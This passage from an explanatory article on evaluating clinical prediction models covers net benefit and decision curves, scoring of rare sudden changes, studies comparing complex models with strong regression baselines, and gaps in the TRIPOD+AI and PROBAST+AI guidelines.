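| Phone if the patient's recent rate is at least 20% | 140 | 42 | 0.0175 |
| Phone if the model's risk is at least 20% | 150 | 45 | 0.0188 |

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains these comparisons using event rates. A model is better than flagging no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold. Here that rate is 45 ÷ 150 = 30%, above the 20% threshold. A model is better than flagging everyone exactly when the event rate among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold. Here that rate is 55 ÷ 850, or about 6%.

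The model passes both tests easily, but so does the patient's recent rate, and the difference between them is only 0.00125. The test tradeoff is one divided by this difference, or 800, so the clinic would have to collect phone data for 800 patient-weeks to gain the equivalent of catching one more bad week with no extra unnecessary calls. If the clinic had compared the model only with "everyone" and "no one", it would have credited the model with almost all of the benefit available from its existing records.

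A model with an excellent AUC can have only slightly more net benefit than treating everyone. Van Calster and colleagues evaluated a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. The model had an AUC of 0.91. At a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for advanced surgery on all the women. Operating on everyone is hard to beat when nearly half of the patients have cancer and missing a cancer is considered so much worse than an unnecessary operation.

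Hoessly warns that the result is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects real harms and benefits. Clinicians may disagree about the threshold, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a reasonable range, such as the 5% to 40% that Van Calster and colleagues report for ovarian tumours. *The continuous net benefit* (2024) extends the method to a continuum of decisions, with prescribing statins as one example. Neither version shows that the intervention works, and if a phone call doesn't help patients through a bad week, the clinic gains nothing from predicting that week.

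### Rare changes

A model that only ties with the baseline on average may still be valuable if it predicts sudden changes. Suppose it reduces the absolute error by 5 points in the 2% of weeks when a patient suddenly gets worse, and increases it by 0.1 points in all other weeks. The gain is 0.02 × 5 = 0.100 and the loss is 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, so the MAE barely changes, but many clinicians would still prefer the model.

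This objection is a good reason to score changes separately, provided that the researchers define a change in advance and count the false alarms. For a fair comparison, both methods should raise the same number of alarms. If the model catches 8 of 20 sudden changes with 40 alarms, and the regression on past scores catches 3 with the same number, the model is probably better at predicting sudden changes. If the regression catches 7, one lucky alarm could explain the difference.

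In all five versions of the intensive care analysis in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, the gated network correctly forecast more of the changed answers than the one-line rule did, by 0.04 to 1.6 percentage points, but was less accurate overall. Whether that gain is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much trouble a false forecast of change would cause the physicians.

Giving changes more weight in training does not always help. Fracarolli and Riezler trained another network with changed answers counting five times as much as the others. It forecast 12.5% of changes correctly but wrongly predicted a change for 3.9% of the stable answers. Their ordinary network without a gate did better on both measures.

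### Stronger regressions in five published studies

Researchers often build their baseline regressions carelessly. In *Stronger Baseline Models*, Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues (2024) examined five well-cited papers and argued that a strong baseline should be easy to interpret, properly tuned for the task, and scored with measures that reflect clinical use. They built such baselines for four of the papers, mostly logistic regressions with added curves or weights. For the covid test and heart disease studies, they also rebuilt the published model.

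| Outcome | Complex model | Its AUC | AUC of the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive covid test | Boosted trees | 0.91 | Almost the same |
| Heart disease, at other hospitals | Transformer | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Death within 90 days of stomach cancer surgery | Combination of several models | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Death from covid | Autoencoder, a neural network that looks for unusual cases | About 0.70 | About 0.83 |

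On the original heart disease data, the rebuilt transformer was 90% accurate and the regression 87%. But the dataset had only 303 patients, so if a tenth of them were used for testing, the difference would be about one patient.

Wolfrath and colleagues could not run a baseline for the fifth paper, on a competition to predict sepsis, because the test data were not public. They point out that the winning team had an AUC of 0.868 in cross-validation, yet at a hospital system that had not supplied training data, the five best teams all had negative scores for clinical usefulness, below the zero that a program would have scored by never raising an alarm.

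The study covers only five papers, chosen by hand, so it can't show how common the problem is, and some of the rebuilt models may differ from the originals. It also leaves out the simplest baseline, which is to predict that every patient survives. Only 8.8% of the surgical patients died, so this forecast is 91% accurate, compared with 84% for the published model and 81% for the regression. For deaths from covid, it is 98% accurate, compared with about 90% for the autoencoder. Such a forecast is useless to a surgeon, so the accuracies in these papers are little evidence that the models are useful.

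The results agree with broader evidence. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cite a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, in which machine learning had no advantage in AUC over logistic regression. Of the 71 studies in that analysis, 56 did not report calibration and only one reported clinical utility. *Machine learning for medical imaging* gives an example in which convolutional neural networks were no better than support vector machines at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans.

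All of these baselines used the same kinds of predictors as the complex models, so they test whether the complexity is worthwhile, not whether the predictors add information beyond the patient's own past.

### What the guidelines say about baselines

Two guidelines influence how researchers report and judge clinical prediction models, and neither requires a comparison with a simple forecast.

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what a paper should report. The version with explanations, *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), tells researchers to refer to existing models, justify developing a new one, confirm that no patient appears in both the training and test data, give confidence intervals, and avoid overstating their findings. The item on performance measures covers comparisons between models only "if relevant", so a paper could follow the whole checklist without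 mentioning the patient's average.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of such studies, has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Reviewers check whether the predictors were available when the model was meant to be used, whether the researchers avoided leaks, and whether they assessed performance appropriately, for example with calibration and net benefit. Researchers can use net benefit to compare the model with treating everyone or no one, but none of the 34 questions concerns a patient's past values.

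This gap matters mainly for models that forecast repeated measurements in the same patients, and reviewers could fix it using a step already in PROBAST+AI. Before answering the tool's questions, they state the purpose of their assessment, including the model they want to use as a comparator. For these models, they could name the patient's own average or last value as the comparator, and mark down any study that did not report how its model compared with it.
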